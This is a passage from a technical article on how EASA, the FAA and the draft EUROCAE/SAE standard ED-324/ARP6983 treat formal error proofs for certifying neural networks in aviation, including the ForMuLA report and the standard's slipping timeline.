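EASA and Collins Aerospace had already studied where formal methods could fit into learning assurance, and published their report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. According to ForMuLA, engineers can use formal methods to assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, in support of several key objectives from the concept paper. Cofer describes the proposal as making formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for those objectives.

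The project tried this on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. The team checked stability, robustness and monotonicity, and used statistical methods to assess the data.

Unlike the surrogates in the earlier sections, the bearing network has no reference function to compare it with at every input, because engineers learn a bearing's true remaining life only when it fails. ForMuLA therefore gives more support to formal methods in general than to error proofs in particular. The report recommends no specific tool, and EASA and Collins Aerospace say the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

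### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to use these characteristics to write requirements for each system, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the last column is my assessment.

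| Characteristic | Meaning | What an error proof contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | A limit on the disagreement at every input in the domain |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | A guarantee inside the domain and none outside |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An upper limit on the average, often a loose one |
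| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | No sampling uncertainty, but no statistical estimate either |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A loose limit, if the engineer also knows how fast f changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | A check between data points, which shows whether gaps in the data caused large errors |

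An error proof therefore addresses precision most directly, along with behaviour inside the domain. Applicants have to be careful with the word "unintended" because the FAA and Cofer use it differently. Cofer's meaning includes wrong outputs between training points, which an error proof can rule out. In the FAA's list, unintended behaviour is whatever the network does outside its domain, where the applicant needs a run-time check on the inputs.

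A separate stability proof is usually better than an accuracy proof for showing sensitivity. If x rises from 4 to 4.02, x² rises by 0.16, and the ten-neuron network's output rises by 0.18. A proof of 5% accuracy would allow the output to rise by up to 1.77, because the network could be 5% too low at 4 and 5% too high at 4.02.

Data completeness is easier to achieve for a surrogate than for most networks, because engineers can run the reference software wherever data are missing. The Collins method does this in any region where verification fails. The cruise-level case didn't test whether the FAA would accept a proof over the whole domain in place of an argument about the training data, and that question remains open.

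### A joint standard, still in draft

Manufacturers want to satisfy both regulators with one set of evidence. Since 2019 a joint committee of the European standards organisation EUROCAE and its counterpart SAE International has been writing a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The committee's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who in 2001 proposed the grid method for verifying fuel-gauge networks.

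The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and gives 7 December as the date of the next meeting. The target has slipped twice. It was set for June 2026 as of August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) later moved it to the third quarter of 2026.

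Comments on the draft account for some of the delay. A first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and a public consultation that summer drew many more. Companion documents to the standard, containing supporting information and worked use cases, are not due until mid-2027.

The first issue covers networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, up to level C. An applicant whose safety assessment gives level A or B can't use it, however complete the proof. In 2023, Cofer had proposed allowing simple networks at every level, including A, if their developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Research on the higher levels continues. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which reports work by GE Aerospace researchers, concerns a level A function.

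Public descriptions of the draft give little detail about formal methods. The committee calls the process "objective based" in its presentation, which normally means that applicants must reach stated goals but may choose how. Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft included a step in which developers show the absence of unintended behaviour through generalisation, stability and robustness. A proof could serve as evidence for all three, and Ducoffe presents the Airbus stability checks under the draft's heading of robustness. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov, another Collins researcher, expects formal methods to "play a large role" in assuring networks on aircraft, but this is a forecast by someone who develops these methods, not a requirement. For conventional software, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers use formal proofs in place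 of some tests.

Both regulators take part in the committee but have reservations. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried mainly about timing, because it needs the standard for rules that it must write under the EU's AI Act. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic control as well as aircraft, to follow a network from its data to its integration, and to reflect practice across many projects. The worry about timing proved justified, because EASA had to cite the unfinished draft in its first rulemaking proposal, on which consultation was due to close in March 2026. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) that the agency was moving on to requirements for specific areas of aviation.

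The FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network they deploy. An error proof should appeal to a regulator with that view, because it holds for the finished network however developers trained it. Applicants in Europe would still have to document their data, training and requirements, but for a surrogate, the proof could be one piece of evidence that both regulators can use.
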